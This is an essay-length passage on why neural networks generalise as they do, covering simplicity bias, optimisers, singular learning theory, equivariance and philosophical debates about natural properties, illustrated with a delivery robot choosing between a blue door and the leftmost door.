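In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) studied untrained networks, so gradient descent could not have affected the results. They gave each network random weights, computed its output at every point of a two-dimensional grid, and measured the complexity of the resulting picture. One measure was the average frequency of the waves that add up to the picture, which is low for broad, gradual changes of shade and high for fine detail.

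The result depended heavily on the activation function, the simple nonlinear step that follows each layer's multiplication and addition. The most familiar one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Virtually every random ReLU network computed a simple function, however many layers it had and however large its weights were. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Other components also shifted the result:

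| Lower complexity | No effect | Higher complexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | number of neurons per layer | other activations |
| small weights | size of the constants added in each layer | large weights |
| layer normalisation (rescaling a layer's values to a standard range) | | more layers |
| residual connections (adding a layer's input to its output) | | multiplying internal values by one another |

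Teney and colleagues built an architecture without such a bias, in which the weights directly set the strength of waves of every frequency. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found it practically useless on new inputs, so gradient descent alone evidently does not guarantee a simple function. In another test, they started training from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones. Training did not end in a complex function, so the architecture mattered more than the starting point.

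They also found that changing a network's architecture can change which property it uses. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits next to a coloured band, with labels that matched both the digit and the colour. They varied a single multiplier in front of the activation function and kept the images and labels the same. Networks with a small multiplier mostly learned the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest with an intermediate multiplier and fell at larger values.

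If the bias comes largely from such components, have engineers picked good ones? *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for better activation functions on more than 20 datasets. Each candidate was a line through about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a fresh network with the current line, and an outer loop moved the points to improve accuracy on examples held back from training. For image classification, a search that began at ReLU ended at a curve almost identical to GeLU, a smoothed ReLU already in wide use, and accuracy barely improved.

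The search produced a different result when the network had to output the digit as a number instead of choosing one of ten categories. On the same images, jagged activation functions, which make complex functions easier to learn, now did clearly better. They also helped on 16 tabular datasets, a type of data on which ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees.

This is some evidence for the earlier suggestion that the world has shaped networks' biases through engineers' choices. But the best bias for the same ten digits depended on the form of the answer, so the categories alone don't determine which bias is best.

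### What the initial weights contribute

Mingard and colleagues weakened the simplicity bias in their tanh networks by raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8. In terms of the bound, Mingard's thesis describes this as a move from a = 1 to values of a below 1. Even at 8, the simplest functions of 7 bits were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions grows so fast with complexity that the remaining bias was too weak to offset this growth. After training, these networks usually arrived at functions more complex than the target, whereas networks with small initial weights usually arrived at simpler ones. The networks with larger initial weights also made many more errors on simple targets.

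Image data showed the same pattern. Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, until the networks classified every training image correctly. Errors on new images increased with the size of the initial weights and with the number of layers. Scrambling a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the advantage of small initial weights. These systems were too large to compute the Bayesian prediction, so the argument here relies on the resemblance to the 7-bit results.

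The size of the initial weights had little effect on ReLU networks, so the importance of initialisation depends on the architecture. Chance also matters, since training from a thousand random starts on the same 64 examples produced many different functions. The optimiser may affect how much the starting point influences the final function. According to *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), random batches and finite step sizes can erase some of that influence.

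### Learning order and the optimiser

Networks also often learn simpler patterns first. They often learn the low-frequency components of a function before the high-frequency ones, a tendency called spectral bias. Even before that, they may ignore the input. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that image networks began by giving the same answer for every image. That answer was the average of the training labels, which is the best constant answer under the loss function they used. People who learned a similar task over three days showed signs of the same early phase.

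The mathematics is clearest in a network of two layers with no nonlinear steps. Such a network learns several patterns that link inputs to outputs, and each has a final strength c fixed by the data. Under suitable starting conditions, the current strength u of a pattern changes at the rate

du/dt = u(c − u).

Because u appears on the right-hand side of the equation, a pattern that starts near zero grows very slowly, then quickly, and levels off at c. If two patterns with final strengths 2 and 1 both start at 0.001, the first reaches half its final strength at time 3.8, when the second has reached only 4 per cent of its own. The second reaches half at time 6.9. The loss therefore falls in steps, with long plateaus and sudden drops. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that researchers have proved this behaviour in certain settings, such as linear networks and two-layer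 nonlinear networks with specific training data. There is still no proof that covers the whole of training, especially for deeper networks.

The order in which a network learns patterns can affect which ones it ends up using. If the stronger of two patterns already accounts for the labels, little error remains from which to learn the other. A robot that learned "leftmost" early would get full reward from then on, so gradient descent would do very little to teach it "blue".

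This order depends on the optimiser. Muon, a recent optimiser, rescales each update so that all patterns in it get equal weight. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, show that a simplified version of Muon makes the two patterns grow at the same speed. They then trained one network with SGD and another with Muon on the same images of handwritten digits, where each image had one bright pixel whose position also indicated the label. To see which clue each network used, they tested both on digits that carried another digit's pixel. The SGD network mostly used the digit's shape, while the Muon network mostly used the pixel.

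In another of their experiments, seven input channels and seven output channels shared a middle layer, and training paired each input channel with only two of the outputs. Both optimisers fitted the training pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD learned the one rule behind all the pairs and extended it to new combinations, while the network trained with simplified Muon memorised each pair separately.

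SGD sometimes generalises worse than Adam, long the most common optimiser. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *The Rich and the Simple*, using images of digits with a small red or green patch in the corner. When they swapped the colours for the test, accuracy was 66.6 per cent with SGD and 86 per cent with Adam, so the SGD-trained network depended more on the patch. They also proved that, for a two-layer network trained on artificial data, gradient descent uses only one of two informative inputs, while a simplified Adam uses both.

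The two sets of results are compatible. Dragutinović and colleagues gradually made their pixel brighter, and beyond a certain brightness SGD did worse than Muon at recognising the shape. SGD appears to favour whichever clue is stronger in the input, whether or not the engineers intended it.

Batch size can matter as well as the choice of optimiser. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, showed that Muon learns patterns one after another if each step uses a small batch of examples. Muon normally discards the size of the gradient, so it learns strong and weak patterns together. In a small batch, noise often flips the direction of the update for a weak pattern but rarely for a strong one, so over many steps Muon learns the strong pattern faster. Smaller batches also gave simpler internal representations in an image model, but the effect was slight in a language model with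 162 million weights, where quadrupling the batch raised the measure of complexity by about 0.6 per cent at most.

How much weight to give the optimiser depends on which choice is being explained. Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why networks generalise at all when almost every function that fits the training data has no simple pattern, and the architecture and initial weights seem to account for most of that. They leave aside the finer differences between training methods. But "blue" and "leftmost" are both simple, so a factor of 10²⁵ between simple functions and average ones does not explain why a network would learn one rather than the other. The experiments with patches and pixels are closer to the robot's case, and in them changing the optimiser was enough to change the result. Ordinary testing may not reveal such a change. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of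 financial forecasting, reports that optimisers can select different functions even when their test errors are statistically indistinguishable.

### Solutions with many neighbours

P(f) counts weight settings across the whole space, while a related account concerns the settings near a single solution. At some solutions, small changes to many of the weights don't make the network's outputs worse, while at others almost any change does. Solutions of the first kind lie in broad basins, where many good settings are close together, so a random search is more likely to land in one.

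Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes this precise. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, use it to compare regions of the space of weights. After n training examples, a region around a solution w has the score

n × ℓ(w) + λ(w) × log n,

and a lower score means that the region has a higher probability given the data. Here ℓ(w) is the average loss, and λ(w) is the local learning coefficient, which is smaller for broader basins and serves as a measure of complexity. It depends on the data as well as on the network.

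The loss term grows much faster than the complexity term as the number of examples n increases, so the more accurate solution eventually becomes more probable. Suppose a crude solution has λ = 10 and an accurate one has λ = 60, and the accurate one's average loss is lower by 0.01. The crude solution stays more probable until n/log n reaches 50/0.01 = 5,000, which takes roughly 54,500 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that alignment training could stop before this point. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, and a rule that satisfies the training data in most cases may be much simpler than the intended one.

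The robot's position is worse because its candidate goals fit the training data equally well. The loss terms cancel, so the odds in favour of the simpler solution are about n raised to the difference in λ. If the difference is 2, the odds are a million to one after 1,000 examples and a hundred million to one after 10,000. More episodes of the same sort would strengthen the existing bias, whether it favoured "blue" or "leftmost".

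These results describe an ideal Bayesian learner, and SGD is not guaranteed to end in the most probable region. Some evidence suggests that SGD behaves similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training problems.

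### The two-part code

The trade-off between accuracy and complexity also has a form that requires no knowledge of basins. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have a set of images, and the sender wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. The sender can first transmit a rule for predicting labels and then transmit corrections wherever the rule falls short. The total length is

(bits to describe the rule) + (bits to correct its predictions).

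If the rule gives the correct label a probability of one half, the correction takes 1 bit. If it gives 90 per cent, the correction takes about 0.15 bits. The rule is described only once, but every example adds a correction. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per label to correct, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits to describe and 0.1 bits per label to correct.

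| Training examples | Total with the colour rule | Total with the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 bits | 2,100 bits |
| 4,750 | 2,475 bits | 2,475 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,100 bits | 3,000 bits |

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether neural networks switch between features as an ideal compressor would. The networks had to judge whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer to some extent, as did a small watermark at the edge of the image in some versions. To use the watermark, a network had to memorise a bank of arbitrary patterns. An ideal compressor would use colour for small datasets and switch to shape at 4,750 examples.

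The networks relied on colour when they had few training examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In the versions with watermarks, they used shape at intermediate amounts of data and then switched to the watermark, which predicted the training labels better but would fail in a new setting. More data therefore helped when it led the networks from colour to shape, but did harm when it led them from shape to the watermark. Marty and colleagues varied the reliability of the clues and the number of watermark patterns, and computed how much data an ideal compressor would need before switching in each case. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, although the networks switched gradually, whereas the compressor would switch abruptly.

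Part of this agreement comes from how they measured how simple a rule is. They trained networks on data where only one clue was informative and added up the extra errors made before the network had learned it. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network needs few examples to learn it. The experiment shows that the ease of learning each clue alone predicts which one wins when they compete. This is a substantial result, but it doesn't show that networks favour rules that are simple by some independent standard, because the experiment measures simplicity by how easily a given architecture and optimiser arrive at a function. Lewis also traded length of definition against fit, but his definitions had to start from the perfectly natural properties, whereas here they start from whatever the network learns easily.

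If two rules make the same predictions in training, they need the same corrections, so more of that data never makes an ideal compressor switch from one to the other. If "leftmost" takes fewer bits to encode than "blue" in the robot's network, it still does after a million episodes.

### Language models and goals

Evidence about language models is much thinner. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues tested an untrained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by drawing random weights 1,000 times and generating 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. The sequences were more repetitive than chance would produce, and replacing the activation function changed how repetitive they were in much the same way as in small networks. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which transformers' bias was so extreme that researchers could construct noisy datasets that the transformers failed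 to learn from. Neither result shows which of two plausible rules a large trained model will adopt. Mingard and colleagues expect that biases other than simplicity contribute much to the success of models such as GPT-4.

Developers first train today's assistants on huge amounts of text and then adjust them with examples and rewards. This later training starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones, so the relevant probabilities are those of functions near the pretrained weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes some complex rules easier to learn, because the model has already learned most of what they require. If so, a model that has read millions of sentences about blue things might learn "the blue door" more easily than a new network would. Their experiments used only randomly initialised networks, so they did not test this.

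Most of the experiments in this section concern classifiers, and a goal is harder to isolate than a label. The robot's network computes a whole policy, which includes steering, avoiding obstacles and holding on to the parcel. Policies for "blue" and "leftmost" would share nearly all of this, and the goals might account for a tiny part of each policy's complexity. A complexity measure applied to the whole policy could miss the difference between the goals. It could even rate the policy with the simpler goal as more complex, if that goal needed more complicated steering.

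In reinforcement learning, the network's behaviour also affects the data it learns from. The formulas above assume a fixed source of examples, but a robot that drifts left in its first episodes will gather most of its later experience on the left. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues list this feedback among the unsolved problems for a theory of how data shape networks. A small early bias towards one goal might then grow because of the data it brings in, and neither P(f) nor the two-part code includes this effect.

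## Can naturalness make a difference once the data, architecture and optimiser are fixed?

Researchers have changed what networks learn by varying optimisers, activation functions and initial weights, without needing to consider whether any property was natural. There is a simple argument that nobody will ever need to. It has the form that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called screening off. Once the nearer causes of an effect are known, a more remote fact gives no further help in predicting it.

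### The screening-off argument

Training is a computation, so a short list of things determines how probable each possible set of final weights is. The list contains the encoded data, the architecture, the way of drawing the initial weights, and the optimiser with its step sizes, batches and stopping rule. Naturalness isn't on it. A training program works on columns of numbers, and none of its instructions depends on whether a column records a natural property. Naturalness can therefore affect the weights only by affecting something on the list. If W stands for the final weights, D, A, I and O for the four items and N for all the facts about which properties are natural, then

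P(W | D, A, I, O, N) = P(W | D, A, I, O).

Suppose one laboratory records which objects are electrically charged. A second uses an instrument that responds to charge in anything that isn't part of a fish. Both test the same objects, none of which is part of a fish, so their data files are identical. Training on either file with the same program and the same random numbers therefore produces the same network.

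The argument needs a small change for reinforcement learning, where the robot's behaviour affects its data. If the robot trains in a simulator, the simulator's code takes the place of the data. If it trains in a real corridor, the argument applies to one update at a time, because each update is determined by the current state of the network and optimiser, together with the inputs and rewards that have arrived.

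The argument that naturalness can't make a difference once the data, architecture and optimiser are fixed rules out only a direct influence, in which gradient descent would favour blue because blue is natural, in addition to any effect of the numbers in the data. Lewis, who denied that eligibility is a fact of psychology, never proposed such an influence. Naturalness could still have a large indirect one. The colour of a real door obviously affects what a robot learns from it, even though nothing outside the computer, including the door, makes any further difference once the camera's pixels are in the file.

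### Two features that always agree

A small calculation shows how much the encoding can matter while the world stays the same. Suppose the delivery robot uses a very simple network to score each door, then goes to the door with the highest score. The network has two inputs, a colour sensor that reads +1 for a blue door and −1 for any other, and a position sensor that reads +3 for the leftmost door and −3 for any other. The score is a weighted sum of the two readings. In training, the blue door is always leftmost, so its inputs are (1, 3), and its target score is 1. The other doors have inputs (−1, −3) and a target of −1.

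Many weights fit these data, including (1, 0), which uses only colour, and (0, 1/3), which uses only position. Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, and each step adds the input multiplied by the error and the step size. With a step size of 0.05, the first step gives (0.05, 0.15) and a score of 0.5 for the blue door. The second gives (0.075, 0.225) and a score of 0.75. The weights stay in the ratio 1 to 3 because every step adds a multiple of (1, 3). *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) relies on the general fact that the first-layer weights in such a network equal their starting values plus a combination of the training inputs. The only weights in the ratio 1 to 3 that fit the data are (0.1, 0.3), with which colour contributes 0.1 to the blue door's score and position contributes 0.9.

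The engineers move the blue door from the left and put the red one in its place. They also train a second robot with the sensors' scales swapped, so that colour reads ±3 and position ±1.

| Door | Score when position has the larger scale | Score when colour has the larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| blue and leftmost (training) | 0.1 + 0.9 = 1 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 |
| blue, not leftmost (new) | 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
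| red and leftmost (new) | −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 | −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 |

The first robot goes to the red door and the second to the blue one, although the engineers have only turned one dial up and another down. The doors, the rewards and the optimiser are the same, and blueness and being leftmost are exactly as natural as before.

The optimiser also affects the result. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, which cancels the difference in scale between the two gradients. Both weights then grow equally and end at 0.25. With position on the larger scale, a blue door away from the left now scores −0.5, so the robot still prefers the leftmost door, but by a smaller margin.

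This example depends on the two features agreeing perfectly. If they sometimes disagreed in training, the data would favour one pair of weights, and in a linear model the effect of scale would largely disappear. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, using artificial inputs with two partly correlated features. They set how often each feature predicted the label, and multiplied one feature by a constant to make it more "available", meaning easier for a model to extract and use. Linear models showed little bias towards the amplified feature, but adding a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units produced one. When both features predicted 90 per cent of the labels, the nonlinear networks relied more on the amplified one, and with enough amplification they preferred it even when it was the worse predictor. Adding more layers increased the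 bias.

Hermann and colleagues found something similar in images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. When the circle covered more pixels, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied too heavily on the circle, even if the square's colour predicted the label better. So the two-feature calculation is a fair guide to nonlinear networks, where the effect persists when the features sometimes disagree.

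*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures a feature's availability by how well the feature lines up with the network's kernel, a function that describes how training on one input changes the output for another. The kernel depends on the architecture and on the numbers that encode the inputs, so this measure does not refer only to the world, and the same feature can have a different availability in another network.

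### Learners that do equally well on a rotated problem

Changing the scales changed the robot's goal. Other changes to the encoding make no difference to how well a network learns, and these are a bigger problem for the view that networks have a built-in preference for natural properties.

The relevant property of a learning method is equivariance. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, call a method 𝒜 equivariant under a transformation g if, for every training set and every new input x,

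𝒜({g(xᵢ), yᵢ})(g(x)) = 𝒜({xᵢ, yᵢ})(x).

The right-hand side is the prediction for x after training on the original inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ. The left-hand side is the prediction for the transformed x after training on the transformed inputs with the same labels. If the method involves chance, the two sides must have the same probability distribution.

In a fully connected network, every input feeds every neuron of the first layer. Such a network is equivariant under rotations if its first-layer weights start from a distribution with no preferred direction, such as a Gaussian, and it is trained with plain gradient descent. Warmuth and colleagues give a short proof. Each first-layer neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, which stays the same if the inputs and weights are rotated together. The gradient for the neuron's weights is the input multiplied by a number that depends on the input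 only through such sums. So if all the inputs and the starting weights rotate together, the first update rotates with them, the sums stay the same, and the same reasoning applies to every later update. The rotated starting weights are as likely as the originals, because their distribution has no preferred direction. The later layers can have any form, since they receive only the sums.

Suppose two networks each have many independent inputs that follow standard Gaussian distributions. The first input is the temperature in Oslo and the second is the price of tea, both rescaled to have an average of zero. One network has to learn whether the rescaled temperature is above zero, and the other has to learn whether the sum of the rescaled temperature and price is above zero. The second property is an unnatural mixture, but rotating the inputs by 45 degrees turns the first problem into the second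 and leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. The two networks will therefore be equally accurate, on average, after any number of examples.

Such even-handedness can greatly increase the number of examples a learner needs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that have *d* entries, of which one is +1 or −1 and the rest are zero. The label is the sign of the nonzero entry. A person would see the rule after a few examples, but a rotation-equivariant learner can use only the lengths of the inputs and the angles between them. If it has seen fewer than *d*/2 examples, at least half of the time the new input's nonzero entry is in a position that no training example used. The new input is then at right angles to all the old ones, whichever sign it has, so the learner can only guess. Overall, it is therefore wrong at least a quarter of the time.

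In general, an equivariant method that learns one target also has to learn every rotated version of it. *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2023) states this as a lower bound: an equivariant method needs at least as many examples to learn a class of functions as the best possible method needs to learn that class together with all its transformed versions. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, had already proved a bound for problems with a single relevant input. Li and colleagues later compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones, which apply the same small pattern detector at every position of an image.

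| Target | Examples an equivariant learner needs | Examples another learner needs |
|---|---|---|
| whether one of *n* inputs exceeds a threshold (Ng) | at least proportional to *n* | proportional to log *n*, with a good method for selecting inputs |
| whether one half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the other half (Li and colleagues) | at least proportional to *d*² | a fixed number, with a convolutional network |
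| whether two white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them (Li and colleagues) | at least proportional to *d* | a fixed number, with a convolutional network |

The first two rows concern rotations. The last concerns learners that are equivariant to reordering of the inputs, which include fully connected networks trained with Adam. Ng's result is about the worst case, in that every rotation-equivariant learner has some problem of this type that is hard for it. In Li and colleagues' main result, a single problem is hard for all rotation-equivariant learners. Li and colleagues also trained networks on small photographs to judge whether the first colour channel was stronger overall than the second, and the convolutional networks did consistently better than the fully connected ones.

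In Ng's experiment, logistic regression had 100 training examples and up to 1,000 inputs, only one of which mattered. With a penalty on the squares of the weights, the method is rotation-equivariant, and its error approached one half as the number of inputs grew. A penalty on the weights' absolute values breaks this symmetry, and the error stayed very low. The second method favours rules that use few inputs. That would be a preference for natural properties if each input recorded one, but the method would favour such rules just as strongly if each input recorded a mixture of temperature and the price of tea.

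All this resembles Putnam's argument about reference. Rotating the inputs and the weights together keeps every sum in the first layer the same, so training goes equally well for the natural target and for its jumbled counterpart. One change offsets the other, as in Lewis's swap of beliefs and desires. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) comes even closer to Putnam's argument. It gives a lower bound for any learner that treats the possible labels as interchangeable names, so that shuffling the names in training shuffles the predictions in the same way.

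But Putnam allowed any permutation, and no useful learner is equivariant under every permutation of its possible inputs. A learner that was could tell only whether it had seen an input before, and would treat all new inputs alike. Networks avoid this because they are equivariant under some transformations but not others. A fully connected network already distinguishes between a rotation and an arbitrary scrambling, and a convolutional network also distinguishes between neighbouring and distant pixels. The architecture and the optimiser break the tie between interpretations in a network, as natural properties do in Lewis's theory.

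The data, architecture and optimiser may shape what a network learns in quite arbitrary ways. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) reports that how well Adam generalises is highly sensitive to rotations of the data, and that its bias towards richer solutions, of the kind Vasudeva and colleagues found, depends on the geometry of the data. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) rotated coordinates inside the network instead. Part of a transformer's attention head depends on two tables of weights only through their product, so one can rotate both tables without changing what the network computes. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only in such a rotation. They stayed indistinguishable under plain gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, and by the end of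 training the products were 56 per cent apart on a standard measure of relative distance. The rotation therefore affected what the networks learned, even though it corresponds to nothing in the world.

### How the world's structure reaches a network

Naturalness could nevertheless have an indirect influence, in at least four ways.

One argument starts with the causes of the data. In *New Work*, Lewis considers a lump of butter that melts in a hot skillet because the skillet's molecules are moving rapidly. He denies that there is a second event in the same place, the skillet's having whatever property plays the role of heat, that also causes the melting. The supposed property is highly disjunctive, because many different phenomena could play the role, and whether the skillet has it depends partly on what goes on elsewhere in the world. He concludes that a property that is too unnatural is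 "inefficacious", in that it can't figure in the conditions under which the events that cause things occur.

If Lewis is right, no very unnatural property has ever caused a pixel to have the value it has. A camera responds to light, not to grueness. This limits what can produce the data, but a network can still compute unnatural properties from them. As *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* points out, anyone with a colour detector and a clock can observe grueness. Similarly, a robot that receives colours and positions has everything it needs for the mixed goal. The same paper gives natural kinds a role only among properties that we consider directly measurable, and notes that scientists can't invent new instruments as easily as new grue-like concepts. The same seems roughly true for networks. Lewis's point helps to explain which inputs a robot has, but explains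 little about what it will do with them.

Regularities in the data increase the influence of naturalness. A property that figures in many laws has many effects, so it tends to leave many traces. A cat differs from a dog in its ears, eyes, gait and voice, whereas "cat or teapot" has no traces beyond those of cats and those of teapots. In a variant of the two-feature calculation, every sensor reads ±1, so scale favours no feature. Nine sensors respond to different traces of a natural property, and one responds to a rival feature that always agrees with it in training. Gradient descent from zero sets every weight to 0.1. The natural property then contributes 0.9 and its rival 0.1, so the network follows the natural property when they conflict. The nine traces have the same effect as the threefold scale did earlier, but this advantage comes from regularities in the world rather than from a choice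 of scale.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) argues, in discussing Goodman's riddle, that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we shouldn't be surprised when the world becomes cumbersome to describe or our predictions fail. A learner that has to predict many things from limited data has a practical reason to use concepts that follow the grain.

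This connection deserves the most weight, since it doesn't depend on human beings and works through ordinary gradient descent. However, a feature can leave many traces without being natural. The large circle in Hermann and colleagues' images was no more natural than the square. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, classify mainly by texture, while people classify solid objects by shape. Hermann and colleagues mention that a network might therefore misclassify a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin is rather like an elephant's. More and larger traces in the encoded input make a feature easier to learn, but those traces depend on where the camera points as well as on the laws of nature.

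The structure of the world also helps to explain what a network learns when designers build that structure into the architecture. Convolution suits photographs because a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right. It looks the same because the laws that govern cats and light are the same in both places. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a more deliberate case, in which researchers build a network whose output rotates with its input. ("Equivariant" here describes the function the network computes, not the method that trains it.) If someone rotates a description of some moving bodies, the accelerations that the network predicts rotate too, as the laws of physics require. Ordinary networks don't generally have this property, so designers take the symmetry from physics and build it into the architecture.

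A symmetry of the laws may not be a symmetry of a particular data set, though. Most chairs stand upright, and sometimes that is useful to know. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) proves that, with a suitable loss, gradient descent on an equivariant network learns the same thing from upright examples as from examples in every orientation. The trained weights then contain no information about which way up things usually are, even though the data does. A regularity in the world therefore affects what a network learns only if the architecture allows it to.

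The last connection is through human labels and writing. People who label photographs sort them into cats and dogs, never into "cats before noon, dogs after", and the people who write the text used to train language models have words for much the same categories. A network trained to reproduce these labels acquires something close to human categories, whether or not it would have found them on its own. How natural its categories are therefore depends on how natural human categories are.

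### Why human standards of similarity suit the world

In his 1969 essay *Natural Kinds*, W. V. Quine argued that every learner needs some innate standard of similarity, since without one it could not generalise from one experience to another. He used natural selection to explain why the innate human standard should match the way the world works. Creatures whose standards led to bad predictions tended to die before they could reproduce, so standards that led to good predictions spread.

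Quine thought the match was imperfect, and his example was colour. People readily sort things by colour, which presumably helped their ancestors find food, but colour matters little in physics. He thought that science gradually replaces the innate standards with better ones. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) applies his account to the features that make image networks easy to fool with slightly altered pictures. Humans can't make sense of these features, and the paper concludes that the features must count as non-natural in Quine's sense.

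Richard Boyd explained in more detail what a learner can match. On his view, a natural kind such as a biological species is often a cluster of properties that occur together because an underlying mechanism keeps them together. Members of a species share a body plan, a diet and a way of reproducing because of common descent and interbreeding, among other causes. Boyd argued that a category is useful for prediction when its users have adapted it to such causes. Hilary Kornblith, in *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993), added a psychological account. Children expect things of one kind to share hidden features as well as visible ones, and people are better at noticing correlations that belong to a cluster than isolated ones. These habits are useful only because the world contains such clusters.

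The calculation with nine sensors suggests that gradient descent may have a similar tendency, since a cluster of traces outweighs a single one. Networks have no ancestors, but engineers select among architectures much as nature selected among animals. Teney and colleagues did this explicitly when they ran an automated search for better activation functions.

Evolution and the selection of architectures both reward success at the tasks that came up. Evolution favoured sensitivity to colour because it was useful, whatever colour's status in physics. An architecture that survives because it does well on photographs may suit the way people take photographs. Success in either case didn't require a choice between "blue" and "leftmost", since a successful animal or network can use both.

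### Can naturalness explain without being a separate cause?

A believer in naturalness can accept all of this and reply that nobody needs to hold the view targeted by the screening-off argument. Smoking causes cancer by changing cells in the lungs. A doctor who knew everything about those cells might learn nothing more from the patient's smoking history, but smoking is still a cause. Naturalness could be a cause in the same way, acting through the data.

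James Woodward's account of causation offers a way to test whether naturalness makes a difference. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second, provided the intervention doesn't affect the second by any other path. Experimenters know what it would take to intervene on smoking, but to intervene on the naturalness of blue they would have to know what naturalness consists in, and philosophers disagree about that.

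If a property's naturalness is a basic fact with no further explanation, we can at least imagine changing it without changing any door, light ray or law of nature. The training data would stay the same, so the robot would too. Gómez Sánchez, in *Naturalness by Law*, gives other reasons to reject this view for properties outside fundamental physics. If it were a basic fact that being a water molecule is natural, that fact would explain why water molecules are alike, but their shared structure of hydrogen and oxygen already explains this. She proposes that for a property to be natural is just for it to figure in a law, where "law" includes modest generalisations such as that spinach is rich in iron.

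Bhogal's *The Package Deal Account of Naturalness* examines a view that the philosopher Barry Loewer suggested. On this "package deal" account, the natural properties are roughly those that appear in the simplest and most informative summary of everything that happens, so one can't change what is natural without changing what happens.

| What naturalness consists in | What an experimenter would have to change | Effect on the weights if the encoded data stay fixed | Effect if the data may change |
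|---|---|---|---|
| a basic fact | that fact alone | none | none |
| figuring in a law (Gómez Sánchez) | the laws | none | probably large |
| appearing in the best summary of events (Loewer) | the pattern of events | none | probably large |

On the last two accounts, naturalness passes a version of the test, but the intervention is so crude that the result is hard to interpret. Suppose the laws changed so that blue no longer figured in any of them. Surfaces would presumably reflect light differently, the camera would record different images, and the robot would learn something else. The change in the light is enough to explain this. If the experimenter held the light and the images constant, the robot would learn what it learned before. The pigment in the paint affects the data, but the further fact that blue is natural doesn't seem to have any effect of its own. Lewis treats fragility similarly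 in a footnote, where he says that when a struck glass breaks, the cause is the stresses frozen into the glass and not its fragility.

A fact can still explain something without being an extra cause. Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit used the term "program explanation" for an explanation that cites a fact ensuring that some suitable cause or other will be present. For example, a square peg won't fit into a round hole of the same width, and its shape explains this better than a list of the particular atoms that got in the way. Similarly, a property's naturalness might ensure that the property leaves plenty of traces for a network to find, even though the traces differ between data sets.

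This version of the reply is hard to fault in principle, and researchers could test it without altering any laws. They could rate many properties for naturalness without looking at how networks treat them, then train networks on ordinary data and see whether the ratings predict which of two matching properties a network uses. If the ratings do predict this, they should stop doing so once the researchers give the rival properties equal scale and equally many traces, and otherwise make their encodings equally easy to learn from. Evidence that different networks share categories is relevant to the first half of this test. The ratings might be of little use for a single robot in a single corridor, because an engineer who can read the sensors' scales already has a better predictor.

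### How could any creature detect a natural joint?

Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, and Jared Warren, in a 2016 paper on Theodore Sider's theory of structure, raised what philosophers call an access problem. If the world has natural joints, how could creatures like us have come to recognise where they are? We can see that a door is blue, but we can't see whether blue is a natural property.

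Bhogal describes a related worry, the mismatch problem. Physicists could agree on a theory of everything that is simple, informative and right about every observation, and on Lewis's view of laws, its laws might still not be the true ones, because the theory might not use the perfectly natural properties. It is hard to see what experiment would reveal the mistake. Sider (2025), in *Accept no substitutes*, treats naturalness as an undefined posit that gets its meaning from its role in our theories, much as a theoretical term in physics does, and denies that Lewis's view opens a troubling gap between the laws and the aims of physics. One could close the gap by defining natural properties as whichever ones successful scientists generalise from. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* objects that we then couldn't use naturalness to work out which properties we should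 generalise from.

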